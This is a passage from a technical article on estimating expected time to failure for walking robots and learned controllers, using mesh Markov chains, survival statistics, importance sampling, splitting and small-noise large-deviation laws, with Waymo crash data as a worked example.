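A policy scores well on this objective if it earns a high reward along a path that a few mesh states can represent. But the policy may still reach many more states when the robot is pushed. Gillen and Byl examined this in a second paper that year, *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies*, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is a common test for reinforcement learning. Their policies were linear functions of the observations, and they recorded the state at the top of each hop. They trained ten policies in each of four ways and built a mesh for each policy using 25 horizontal pushes of up to 15 newtons. They divided the state space into boxes instead of using a threshold distance, which makes it quick to look up whether a state is new. The table gives the average number of mesh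 states.

| Training | Box size 0.4 | Box size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.9 | 2,975.2 |
| Standard, with noise | 40.7 | 2,133.3 |
| Fractal-dimension reward | 26.0 | 684.4 |
| Fractal-dimension reward, with noise | 15.1 | 297.2 |

With the smaller boxes, the new reward and noise together reduced the mesh to a tenth of its size. Some of the reduction may come from longer training, because the policies with the new reward started as fully trained standard policies and trained for another 250 rounds. Gillen and Byl took the policy with the smallest mesh from each of the two groups trained with noise and meshed it with 100 random pushes. The dimension was 3.83 for the standard policy and 3.16 for the one with the new reward.

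The experiment compared mesh sizes but not failure times, so it leaves open whether the more compact policies fell less often. In the biped, the policy with the smaller mesh had the longer expected time to failure, but that comparison included only two policies. A policy that returned the robot to exactly the same state after every mild push, but fell at every strong one, would have a tiny mesh, and its expected time to failure could still be short.

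The hopping robot fell fairly soon under these policies, so Gillen and Byl could check the calculated failure time by simulation. Their largest mesh gave an expected time to failure of 110.2 hops, 30% more than the simulated mean of 85. Sampling error does not explain the gap, because the standard error of the simulated mean was only 1.6 hops over 2,500 runs.

### Where mesh error comes from

Rounding is one source of error. Whenever the robot lands near a state in the mesh, the method continues from that state instead of the true one. If a series of pushes each shifted the gait by 0.4 of the threshold, a real robot would accumulate the shifts and might fall after ten of them. In the mesh, each landing may be rounded back to the state before it, so the modeled robot never drifts.

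Rounding also undermines the assumption that the next state depends only on the present one. *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (2025) reports experiments in which a learned policy controlled a pendulum whose state variables were divided into bins, and notes that the binned process is no longer a Markov chain. Where the pendulum goes next depends on where it lies within its current bin, which in turn depends on how it got there, but a mesh treats every visit to a bin alike.

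Byl and Tedrake spread each landing over several neighbouring mesh states, which adds noise, so they expected a mesh to understate the true time to failure. To see how much this mattered, they meshed an unpowered compass gait on a perfectly even slope, where it should walk forever. The second-largest eigenvalue was 1 to within the software's precision, so the added noise did not itself cause falls. But the Hopper mesh, which assigned each landing to a single box, overstated the expected time, so a mesh estimate can't be assumed to be a safe lower limit.

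The choice of disturbances can also cause errors. The Hopper mesh used 100 fixed pushes, while the simulated runs drew a new push at every hop. Gillen and Byl settled on 100 by adding pushes until two random sets produced meshes of the same size. This is a reasonable test of whether the mesh covers the states the robot usually reaches, but it can easily miss the rare pushes that cause falls. If one push in 1,000 makes a robot fall, a random set of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no such push, and the calculated time to failure may then be infinite. Saglam guarded against this on sloping ground by widening the range of slopes until the robot could not walk at either extreme.

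For the Hopper, the calculated time appeared to approach the simulated one as the boxes shrank, so rounding probably accounts for at least part of the 30% difference. Early falls probably do not contribute, because runs that fail before settling into a regular gait would lower the simulated mean but also push the standard deviation above the mean, and here the standard deviation was slightly below it.

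Meshes can be much more accurate than this. For one of his hand-designed biped controllers, Saglam built meshes of 372, 5,470 and 77,329 states and obtained almost the same expected times from all three. These times also closely matched the averages of 10,000 simulated runs on each of four rough terrains. The smallest mesh was enough because the controller kept the robot's state close to a two-dimensional surface. Nobody has shown that learned policies in general do the same.

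### Controllers that maximise the expected time

The same table of transitions can be used to design a controller. Byl and Tedrake did this in 2009 for their motorised compass gait. Once per step the policy chose a target angle between the legs from 11 values between 15° and 40°, and a simple feedback controller drove the hip motor towards it. The robot also pushed off with the same force at every step. To find the best choice in each mesh state, they used value iteration, which repeats the update

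$$V(i) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_j Q^a_{ij}\,[\,1 + \gamma V(j)\,]$$

until the values settle. Here $Q^a$ contains the transition probabilities under action $a$, and the sum runs over safe states only. With $\gamma = 1$ this would maximise the expected number of successful steps.

Byl and Tedrake used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ to keep the values finite. Strictly, their controller maximised a discounted sum in which a step 30 steps ahead counts about 4% as much as the next one. The discounting matters little if the effects of each choice fade within a few steps, as they seem to for these walkers. It could matter for a robot whose choices have delayed consequences, such as an overheated motor.

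On level ground whose height varied from step to step with a standard deviation of half a centimetre, the optimised walker lasted about 10,000 steps without terrain information, and more than a billion when its controller was given the height of the next foothold. An unpowered walker of the same build, going down a 4° slope with the same roughness, lasted 9.3 steps. The difference between the two walkers reflects the benefit of a motor more than the benefit of maximising expected time.

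The repeating track provided a better test of the objective. Byl and Tedrake ran a single round of value iteration on it, starting from values already calculated for random terrain. The resulting policy accounted for only the next step, but it did well even on terrain so rough that a fully optimised policy could barely keep walking. When the round started from values of zero instead, the policy could distinguish actions only by whether the robot would survive the next step, and it walked badly. Surviving the next step is a poor goal by itself because it ignores the condition in which the robot lands. The expected time to failure from each state takes that condition into account.

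Saglam tuned the parameters of one controller for a five-link biped in three ways, to maximise speed, to minimise energy use and to maximise the expected number of steps before failure on slopes with a standard deviation of 5°. On that terrain, the controllers tuned for speed or energy were expected to fail in fewer than 1.5 steps, while the one tuned for expected steps was expected to last about 10,000. A compromise version that had to last only 100 steps walked about 50% faster than this most robust controller and used 13% less energy per unit of weight and distance.

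A policy optimised on a mesh can also exploit the mesh's errors. Saglam designed a policy that switched between five controllers at each step, according to the robot's state and a noisy reading of the next slope. He optimised it on a mesh of 59,804 states, where it performed very well, but it did poorly when he evaluated it on a finer mesh of 199,358 states. The policy had relied on distinctions between states that existed only in the coarse mesh.

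Saglam fixed this by optimising as if the robot might be mistaken about which mesh state it was in. On slopes with a standard deviation of 3.5°, the new policy had an expected time to failure of 1.8 billion steps on the finer mesh, compared with 14 million for the best single controller. He checked the method by simulation on rougher ground. With a standard deviation of 7°, the mesh gave 637 steps and 10,000 simulated runs averaged 633. With 10°, the figures were 34.0 and 35.2. The agreement supports the method where falls are common, but it is weaker evidence for the gentler terrain, where falls depend on much rarer events.

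### Work since 2020

Little work from 2025 or 2026 seems to calculate expected failure times for learned controllers from a mesh or any other explicit Markov chain. One likely obstacle is the dimension of the system. Even for the Hopper policy trained with the fractal-dimension reward, halving the box size made the mesh about nine times larger, and many current robots have far more joints. Researchers mostly test learned controllers by running them for a short time under a range of disturbances.

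*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) reports the closest recent measure, an average time to fall. In its tests, a biped was pushed with constant forces of up to 30 newtons, and each trial ended when it fell or after 10 seconds. A policy trained on an accurate model of the leg linkages lasted 8.48 seconds on average. Adding an adversary during training raised this to 9.71 seconds, which the paper reports as a 14% improvement. The cut-off makes the gain look small. The average shortfall from 10 seconds fell by four-fifths, from 1.52 to 0.29 seconds, and the true failure times may differ by much more. These figures average over a chosen grid of steady forces, not random disturbances, so they are not expected times to failure under noise.

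Other work reports only whether the robot survived. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) compares controllers by average survival over 60 disturbance conditions. The learned controller survived in 77.3% of cases and a model-based one in 50.4%. This percentage depends on how many of the conditions are easy, and it cannot distinguish two controllers that would both survive the test but fail at different times afterwards.

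*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that most benchmarks last seconds or minutes, although robots in use must work for days. It recommends measures such as the number of human interventions per operating hour. *Habilis-β* (2026) uses this kind of test for a learned policy that controls robots handling objects. The robot repeats its task for a fixed period, typically an hour, and an intervention is counted whenever it exceeds a time limit or an operator has to stop it. The robot is then reset and continues. If interventions come at a constant rate, dividing the running time by the number of interventions gives an estimate of the expected time to failure, with a stuck robot counted as a failed one.

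## Estimating the expected time from runs

Dividing total running time by the number of failures gives an estimate of the expected time to failure without a mesh or a model of the robot. The estimate uses the runs that never failed as well as those that did, but it is only reliable if the hazard rate is constant.

### Total time divided by failures

Suppose a policy has a constant hazard rate $p$, and a set of runs contains $n$ steps in total and $k$ failures. Every step is then an independent trial with probability $p$ of failure, so the probability of this record is

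$$p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

This is largest when $p = k/n$. The expected time is $1/p$, so the estimate is

$$\hat M = \frac{n}{k}.$$

With a constant hazard, ten runs of 1,000 steps are as informative as a thousand runs of ten steps.

If a tester repeated the whole test many times, the number of failures, $k$, would vary with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}$. The relative error of the estimate is therefore about $1/\sqrt{k}$, however long the policy lasts.

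Estimating the mean time to failure to within about 10% takes about 100 failures, so the total running time must be about 100 times the mean. Saglam's switching policy, which has a calculated mean of 1.8 billion steps, would need about 180 billion steps. With fewer failures, the uncertainty extends much further above the estimate than below it.

| Failures | 95% interval for the true mean, as a multiple of the estimate |
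|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 to 39.5 |
| 3 | 0.34 to 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.54 to 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.82 to 1.23 |

With no failures, the formula divides by zero, but the test still gives a lower bound on the mean. When $p$ is small, the probability of surviving $n$ steps is about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. If the true mean were below $n/3$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ steps would have been less than 5%, so $n/3$ is a 95% lower confidence bound on the mean.

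To show that a policy lasts at least 10,000 steps on average, a tester needs 30,000 steps without a failure. Even a policy with a true mean of 100,000 steps has a 26% chance of failing at least once during those steps.

Both the estimate and the bound can be badly wrong if the hazard changes over time. Short runs, however many there are, contain no evidence about failures that only happen late. For the robot whose battery always runs out after 1,000 steps, a thousand runs of 500 steps each would contain no failures, and the bound would put the expected time at 167,000 steps or more.

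### Runs that stop before they fail

Most test runs have a time limit, and operators sometimes stop a run early for other reasons. Statisticians call a run censored if it ends before the policy fails, because its time to failure is known only to be longer than the time observed.

Suppose a robot makes six runs with a limit of 1,000 steps. Three end in falls, at steps 200, 500 and 800. An operator stops another at step 300 because the laboratory is closing, and the last two reach the limit. Averaging only the three falls gives 500 steps, which is too low because it leaves out the two longest runs. Treating all six stopping times as failure times gives 633, which is also too low. The constant-hazard formula divides the total of 3,800 steps by the three falls and gives 1,267.

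The Kaplan-Meier estimate avoids the assumption of a constant hazard. It works out the survival function one failure time at a time:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of runs that fail at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number still under observation just before it. In the example, all six runs are under observation at step 200, so the estimated survival drops to $5/6$. The run that the operator stopped at step 300 leaves the count without lowering the curve. Four runs remain at step 500, and the estimate drops to $5/6 \times 3/4 = 0.625$. At step 800 it drops to $0.625 \times 2/3$, or about 0.42, where it stays until the limit.

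Adding up this curve over the first 1,000 steps gives an estimated restricted mean of 721 steps. An estimated 42% of runs outlast that limit, so any estimate of the full mean depends on an assumption about the hazard after step 1,000. The usual assumption is that the hazard is constant, in which case the logarithm of the Kaplan-Meier curve should fall in a roughly straight line. Plotting it gives only a partial check, because the data stop at 1,000 steps.

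The method also requires the reason for stopping a run to be unrelated to its risk of failure. Stopping because the laboratory is closing meets this condition. But an operator who catches the robot whenever it starts to wobble removes runs that were about to fail, which makes the curve too high, so those interventions should count as failures.

### What episode limits hide

Standard reinforcement learning tasks usually have an episode limit. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the policy earns one point for every step until the pole falls or the episode ends, usually after 500 steps. The average score is therefore a restricted mean. If the hazard is constant, the restricted mean for a limit of $L$ steps is

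$$R = M\,[1 - S(L)].$$

With a limit of 1,000 steps, policies of very different robustness get nearly the same score.

| True mean (steps) | Average score | Chance of a perfect score in ten episodes out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 632 | Under 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 952 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 995 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 999.5 | 99% |

The policies with mean times to failure of 10,000 and 100,000 steps differ by only 43 points in mean score. The weaker one's score has a standard deviation of about 170 points across episodes, so its average over ten episodes has a standard error of about 55. Ten episodes are therefore too few to reliably tell the two policies apart by score.

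Reporting the share of episodes that ended in failure, along with the average score, would recover much of the lost information. The average score divided by that share is the expected time to failure, again assuming a constant hazard. The policy that averages 952 points fails in 9.5% of its episodes, so its expected time is 952 divided by 0.095, or about 10,000.

In many tasks the score measures more than survival. In *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gillen and Byl trained their Hopper policies in episodes of 1,000 time steps, with a reward for forward speed and a small penalty for effort. With this reward, a fast policy that falls near the end of an episode can outscore a slower one that never falls. Training also gives the policy no reward for surviving past 1,000 steps.

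### Importance sampling

If failures are too rare to count, a tester can use importance sampling, which means making failures more common in simulation and then correcting the estimate for that change. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) applied this to learned policies whose risk depended on how an episode started.

1. During training, record the start of each episode and whether it ended in failure. The policy is still weak at this stage, so failures are common.
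2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure, $f(x)$, from the starting condition $x$.
3. To test the final policy, draw a start from the ordinary distribution and keep it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. Otherwise, draw again.
4. Run the policy from the start that was kept.
5. Give each failure a weight equal to the ordinary probability of its start divided by the probability of that start under the new sampling. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs.

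In symbols, the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the ordinary and the new distributions of starts, and $C_t$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The square root in step 3 minimises the variance of the estimate when the predictions are exact.

The estimate is unbiased if $q$ gives a nonzero probability to every start from which the policy can fail, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability. Errors in the predictor then make the method less efficient but do not bias it.

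An unbiased estimate can still be misleading. Suppose 1% of starts are dangerous and lead to failure one time in ten, while the others lead to failure one time in 1,000. The two groups contribute about equally to an overall failure probability of roughly 0.002. If a tester takes 99.9% of the runs from the dangerous group, a test of 2,000 runs includes only about two ordinary starts and will almost certainly record no failures among them, so the estimate will be about 0.001, half the true value. In about one such test in 500, an ordinary start fails, and because its weight is 990, the estimate jumps to about 0.5. The average over many tests is correct because these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

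The same problem arises when a tester changes the noise at every step instead of the start. The weight of a run is then the product of one ratio per step, which can become very large over a long run. For example, if the tester raises the probability of a bad push from 0.1% to 1% per step, a run of 1,000 steps without a bad push has a weight of about 8,500. Importance sampling of the noise therefore works best over short runs.

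Uesato and colleagues tested their method on a simulated 21-joint humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that failed if it hit a wall. They trained five humanoid policies for about 300,000 episodes each. After training, the median policy fell once per 110,000 randomly chosen episodes, so a random test of about 300,000 episodes, as many as in training, had a more than 5% chance of finding no falls.

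Ordinary testing took 510,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while importance sampling took 15,000. For the car, they took 11,000 and 750. The gain for the humanoid is believable because the researchers had separately measured the true failure probability with 20 million random episodes. The 510,000 episodes are also about what we would expect from simple counting, since they would include nearly five falls on average at the median policy's failure rate. Estimating the probability to within 10% by counting would take 11 million episodes.

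Finding a single failure was far easier than estimating how often failures happen. Uesato and colleagues needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall when they tested the most dangerous-looking start out of many. But such a search doesn't give a failure probability, because it can find the same weakness repeatedly and miss others.

They also used importance sampling to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies saved at different stages of training. In the ordinary random test, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. The policy chosen by importance sampling had an expected number of episodes to failure more than three times as high as the policy chosen by the random test.

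The method depends on the final policy failing in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. Replaying the starts that had caused falls in training was less reliable. For one of the five humanoid policies, none of those starts still caused a fall, although the policy could fall from others.

### Multilevel splitting

Another approach leaves the noise unchanged and concentrates the simulation on runs that are already close to failure. It measures this closeness with a score, such as the tilt of a robot's torso, and divides the score into a series of levels.

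1. Start many runs from normal operation. Follow each until it reaches the first level or ends without reaching it, for instance by returning to normal or running out of time.
2. Record the fraction that reach the level, and save their complete states at that moment.
3. Start a new batch of runs from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh noise, and record the fraction that reach the next level.
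4. Repeat until the last level, which is failure itself.
5. Multiply the fractions.

Suppose the levels are tilts of 10°, 20° and 30°, followed by a fall, and a run has a 10% chance of completing each of these four stages. The probability of a fall is then 1 in 10,000. If the chance of reaching the next level depends little on how the robot reached the current one, 1,000 short runs per stage estimate this probability with a relative error of about 19%. Ordinary simulation would need about 280,000 runs for the same accuracy.

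The product is unbiased if the tester fixes the levels in advance and the saved state contains everything that affects the future, including the policy's memory and any time remaining. Choosing the levels from the same runs can introduce a small bias unless the algorithm is designed to avoid it. A poor score can make the estimate unreliable, though not biased. If a robot usually falls because its foot slips while its torso is upright, a score based on tilt directs most of the simulation to tilted states that have little to do with falling, and the estimate will usually be too low.

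Splitting would help little with the rimless wheel, because a failure caused by a single bad slope has no intermediate stages to save. Importance sampling suits that case better, because the tester can make bad slopes more common. Uesato and colleagues rejected a related method for the humanoid because their data recorded only whether it fell, not how close it came to falling.

Ordinary simulation has also become much faster. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* describes simulating millions of noisy paths at once on graphics processors to choose control actions. A million runs are enough to estimate a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10%, but estimating a probability of 1 in 100 million with the same relative accuracy would still take ten billion runs.

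### From a failure probability to an expected time

Both methods give the probability $F$ of failing within an episode or some other stretch of operation of length $L$. If every episode starts afresh, the expected number of episodes until failure is $1/F$. For a system that runs continuously with a constant hazard, the expected time to failure is about $L/F$ when $F$ is small.

The second formula requires the stretches to start from states typical of long operation, but the humanoid started each episode in a random standing pose. If awkward starting poses cause most of its falls, a humanoid that is already standing steadily could last much longer than 110,000 episode lengths.

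A safer conversion divides continuous operation into cycles, with a new cycle starting each time the system returns to the same normal state. The expected time to failure is the average length of a cycle divided by the probability that a cycle ends in failure. In the three-state example, a cycle starting at the centre lasts 101 steps on average and one in ten ends in failure, which gives the exact answer of 1,010 steps.

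Taking the inverse introduces a small bias even if the estimate of $F$ is unbiased. With about 100 failures from ordinary sampling, the estimated time is about 1% too long on average. With only a few failures, the bias is much larger.

### Driverless cars

A fleet of driverless taxis is a large test of this kind, measured in distance instead of time. In September 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, published crash data for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas up to the end of June. The crash totals below are calculated from the crash reductions that Waymo reports relative to human drivers in the same areas.

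| What counts as failure | Crashes | Miles per crash | 95% interval | Miles per crash, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 90 million | 31 to 440 million | 4.7 million |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 3.4 million | 2.7 to 4.3 million | 620,000 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1.5 million | 1.3 to 1.7 million | 265,000 |

Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate, but even the lower end of the interval is more than six times the human figure. The count could still rise because Waymo excludes a case from this category until it has the police report.

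The previous edition of Waymo's data, which covers 220.6 million miles through March 2026, also implies three serious crashes. The estimate rose from 74 to 90 million miles per serious crash because the cars drove farther without another one. At the earlier rate, there was about a 50% chance of no serious crash in those extra miles, so the rise is not evidence of improvement.

Three of the five areas had no serious crashes, so the zero-failure bound applies there. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles without a serious crash give a lower bound of 22 million miles per crash, compared with 6.7 million for human drivers. In Austin, the bound is 7.0 million and the human figure is 5.9 million. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles give a bound of 2.9 million, which is below the human figure of 4.5 million, so the record there does not yet show that the cars are safer. All three bounds are also somewhat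 too high, because the cities were selected after they were known to have had no serious crashes.

The definition of failure changes the estimate far more than statistical error does. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 crashes in six months under the federal definition, which includes any physical contact. At the fleet's pace in spring 2026, that is very roughly one contact every 130,000 miles, several hundred times as often as a serious crash. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US insurers' road-safety institute (IIHS), counts only crashes serious enough to report to the police. It reports 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, or one every 780,000 miles. The study's rate for human drivers, given in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), works out to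 one every 246,000 miles.

Many of these crashes are not failures of the driving policy. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes from seven months that caused an injury or opened an airbag. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo, 48 times from behind. Excluding those 72 would raise the estimate from about 1.3 million to about 17 million miles per crash, but the new estimate would be based on only six crashes. It would also ignore some mistakes by the cars, which sometimes stopped in bad places.

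An estimate can also be too high because it leaves out some failures. In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a lane of a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A car steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes involving contact with its own vehicle, so a crash like this one does not shorten the estimated distance to failure.

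Waymo recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. In its example, one system improves on human drivers from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash, and another improves from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first prevents a quarter of crashes and the second prevents half. Likewise, the ratio of two expected times to failure shows the proportional change in the failure rate, but their difference does not.

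The published totals also combine many versions of the software, so they describe an average of past policies rather than the one now on the road. Between the March and June editions, the cars drove 50.7 million miles and had 27 injury crashes, or one every 1.9 million miles, compared with one every 1.4 million before. The difference could easily be due to chance, since there were so few crashes, or to a change in where the cars drove.

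Analyzing each version separately would leave even less data, and Waymo already considers its total mileage too low to analyze fatal crashes on their own. Uesato and colleagues imagined a manufacturer that could accept at most one crash caused by its car per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence would require 300 million miles without such a crash, which is more than Waymo's cars had driven in these five areas under all versions combined.

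## How the expected time depends on the strength of the noise

An expected time to failure applies to one strength of noise, and a modest change in that strength can change the time enormously. Without terrain information, Byl and Tedrake's motorised walker lasted about 76 steps when step heights varied by one centimetre, and about 10,000 when they varied by half a centimetre. When the noise is weak, a general law describes how fast the expected time grows as the noise weakens further.

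### The small-noise law

Suppose Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ acts continuously on a system:

$$dX = b(X)\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

Here $b(X)$ is the velocity that the closed-loop system would have without noise, and $W$ is Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk. Without noise, the system settles at a resting state. The mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell proved that, as the noise gets weaker,

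$$\sigma^2 \log E[T] \to V.$$

The expected time grows roughly like $e^{V/\sigma^2}$. The constant $V$ is the least effort a disturbance needs to push the system from its resting state out of the safe region.

"Effort" has an exact meaning here, which Almada Monter (2018), in *Scaling Limit for the Diffusion Exit Problem*, sets out. To drive the system along a path $\varphi$, a disturbance must supply the difference between the velocity along the path and the velocity that the system would have by itself. The effort is half the integral of the square of this difference:

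$$I(\varphi) = \frac{1}{2}\int |\dot\varphi(t) - b(\varphi(t))|^2\,dt.$$

The quasi-potential of a state is the least effort needed to reach it from rest, however long that takes. $V$ is the lowest quasi-potential on the edge of the safe region.

The probability that noise drives the system along a path with effort $I$ is roughly $e^{-I/\sigma^2}$. When $\sigma$ is small, a path that takes even slightly more effort is far less likely than the least-effort path, so the least-effort path alone determines the exponent. According to *A Kramers' type law for the first collision-time of two self-stabilizing diffusions* (2022), the system almost always fails by leaving near the point on the edge that takes the least effort to reach. The starting state does not appear in the law because, as *Large Deviation Theory for Parameter Estimation in Simple Neuron Models* (2017) explains, the system returns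 to rest from any safe start long before it escapes.

*Statistical mechanics of spontaneous behavior* (2026) derives that, for a particle in an energy landscape, $V$ is twice the height from the valley floor to the lowest pass, which is the exponent in Kramers' law. Most controlled machines do not simply move downhill in an energy landscape, but the definition of $V$ still applies to them.

The theorem assumes that $b$ is smooth, that the noise has no memory and acts in every direction, and that the safe region is bounded. It also assumes that without noise the system would return to its resting state from anywhere in that region. Learned controllers often meet these conditions only in part. A walking robot's joint speeds jump when a foot lands, and random slopes push it in only a few of its many directions. It also has a gait cycle instead of a resting state, although a regular gait becomes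 a resting state when sampled once per stride. A similar law holds for such step-by-step systems under Gaussian noise, with a sum over steps in place of the integral. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) extends the law to disturbances that come from a fast chaotic process instead of true noise.

The law does not specify the factor that multiplies $e^{V/\sigma^2}$. *Large Deviation Theory for Parameter Estimation in Simple Neuron Models* states that this factor can strongly bias an estimate based on the exponential alone.

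### A linear example

Take a system with one variable $x$, such as a tilt that a controller corrects at a speed proportional to its size:

$$dx = -kx\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

The system fails when $x$ reaches $a$ or $-a$. The cheapest way to push it out is to make it retrace its natural return to rest in reverse, so that it moves away from zero at speed $kx$. The disturbance must cancel the controller's correction of $kx$ and add another $kx$, so its total push is $2kx$. Since $dt = dx/(kx)$ along this path,

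$$V = \frac{1}{2}\int (2kx)^2\,dt = \int_0^a 2kx\,dx = ka^2.$$

A disturbance that has to reach the edge within a time of $1/k$ needs about 16% more effort than this.

The expected time grows roughly like $e^{ka^2/\sigma^2}$, so halving $\sigma$ multiplies the exponent by four. Doubling the permitted error $a$ has the same effect, as Meerkov and Runolfsson found for the tip of their flexible arm.

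This system also has an exact solution, so we can check the law. A formula that Grebenkov (2014), in *First Exit Times of Harmonically Trapped Particles*, derives can be rearranged, for a start at $x = 0$, as

$$E[T] = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{k}\int_0^{a\sqrt{k}/\sigma} e^{z^2}\,\mathrm{erf}(z)\,dz,$$

where erf is the error function. With $k = a = 1$, it gives these times.

| Noise strength $\sigma$ | Exponent $V/\sigma^2$ | $e^{V/\sigma^2}$ | Exact expected time |
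|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 55 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 8.9 million | 2.0 million |

Halving $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the expected time by 19, and halving it again to 0.25 multiplies it by 74,000. The exponential $\exp(1/\sigma^2)$ alone overestimates the expected time by a factor of two at $\sigma = 0.5$ and by a factor of more than four at $\sigma = 0.25$. These errors are consistent with the law, which describes only the logarithm of the expected time. The value of $\sigma^2 \log E[T]$ rises from 0.37 to 0.83 and then to 0.91, toward its limit of 1.

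The starting point matters little when the noise is weak. At $\sigma = 0.25$, starting halfway to the edge shortens the expected time by only 27 out of 2.0 million, and starting nine-tenths of the way there shortens it by about 5%. A constant force matters much more. If it moves the resting point a tenth of the way towards one edge, $V$ falls from 1 to 0.81 and the expected time drops to about 220,000. If it moves the resting point past the edge, the system leaves even without noise, and Grebenkov shows that the expected time no longer grows exponentially as the noise weakens.

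### How rankings reverse

Because the factor in front of the exponential also matters, the policy that lasts longest at one noise strength may not do so at another. Suppose the expected times of two policies are

$$T_1 = 100\,e^{1/\sigma^2} \quad\text{and}\quad T_2 = e^{3/\sigma^2}.$$

| Noise strength $\sigma$ | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | 20 |
| 0.66 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
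| 0.5 | 5,460 | 163,000 |

A tester who used only $\sigma = 1$ would find that the first policy lasts about 14 times as long as the second, but at $\sigma = 0.5$ the second lasts 30 times as long as the first. The first policy's factor of 100 might mean only that its system does everything 100 times more slowly, including failing. The second policy has three times the $V$, so it takes a stronger disturbance to make it fail. With weak enough noise, the policy with the larger $V$ always lasts longer, but how weak the noise must be depends on the factors in front of the exponentials.

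### The walkers' curves

Byl and Tedrake calculated how the expected time to failure of their rimless wheel changes with the roughness of the ground. It is about 643,600 steps at a standard deviation of 1.5° and falls smoothly and steeply as the ground gets rougher. Their plot runs up to a standard deviation of 3°, and its vertical axis has to cover fourteen powers of ten.

The curve for the unpowered compass gait has a similar shape. On an average slope of 4°, this walker lasts about 180,000 steps when the standard deviation is 0.5°. At 1.0°, the paper gives 390 steps in one caption and "only 20 steps or so" in another, and both values also appear in the 2008 conference version. The larger value seems more likely, because the plot's vertical axis starts at 100 steps while its horizontal axis continues to 1.4°.

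The discrepancy greatly changes the estimate of $V$. Fitting $c\,e^{V/\sigma^2}$ to 180,000 and 390 steps gives a $V$ of about 2.0 (in squared degrees), and replacing 390 with 20 gives about 3.0. At a standard deviation of 0.25°, the first fit predicts roughly $10^{16}$ steps and the second roughly $10^{21}$. Two points are too few for such a long extrapolation anyway, especially since noise that topples the walker within a few hundred steps is hardly weak.

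Byl and Tedrake also analysed a compass gait with a different distribution of mass. From a good start, both versions walk forever on a perfectly even slope, but when the slope varies with a standard deviation of 0.5°, the second lasts only about 20 steps. A test without noise could not have revealed this difference, except perhaps by showing that the second version recovers from a narrower region of states.

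For the better walker, that region keeps nearly the same shape when the standard deviation rises from 0.5° to 1.0°. On the rougher ground, the walker's states spread more widely within the region, so the outer part of the quasi-stationary distribution reaches the region's edge more often and the walker falls sooner.

The size of an improvement also depends on the noise. Letting the motorised walker see the height of the next foothold multiplied its expected time to failure by about 160 when step heights varied by one centimetre, and by roughly 100,000 or more when they varied by half a centimetre. Byl and Tedrake optimised their policies using the statistics of each terrain, so the comparison is between the best policies for each terrain rather than the same two policies on both.

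### Noise with a limit

The small-noise law does not apply if the noise is bounded. The system may then never fail, like the rimless wheel on slopes that stay close to their average. In the linear example, if the disturbance is a push whose maximum size is below $ka$, the controller's correction overcomes it before $x$ reaches $a$, and the expected time is infinite.

The change from safe to unsafe can be abrupt. Suppose $x$ halves at every step, and then a coin toss adds or subtracts $c$:

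$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_t \pm c.$$

Starting from zero, $|x|$ can never reach $2c$. If failure means $x$ going above 1 or below $-1$, the system never fails with $c = 0.49$. If $c$ is about 4% higher, at 0.51, the expected time to failure is between 63 and 127 steps, because seven pushes in a row in the same direction always cause failure and fewer than six never do.

This is why Saglam and Byl (2015), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Robustness of Bipedal Walking Gaits on Rough Terrain*, made their simulated ground rough enough for every controller to fail eventually, with slopes from −20° to 20°. If the range had been too narrow, several controllers could have had infinite expected times, and the measure could not have ranked them. The largest disturbance that each controller always survives would then be a better basis for comparison.

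### Noise with rare large jumps

Some disturbances are far more extreme than a Gaussian distribution would predict. A delivery robot may roll over small bumps all day and then hit a kerb. Researchers model such noise with heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of a jump larger than $y$ falls only as a power of $y$.

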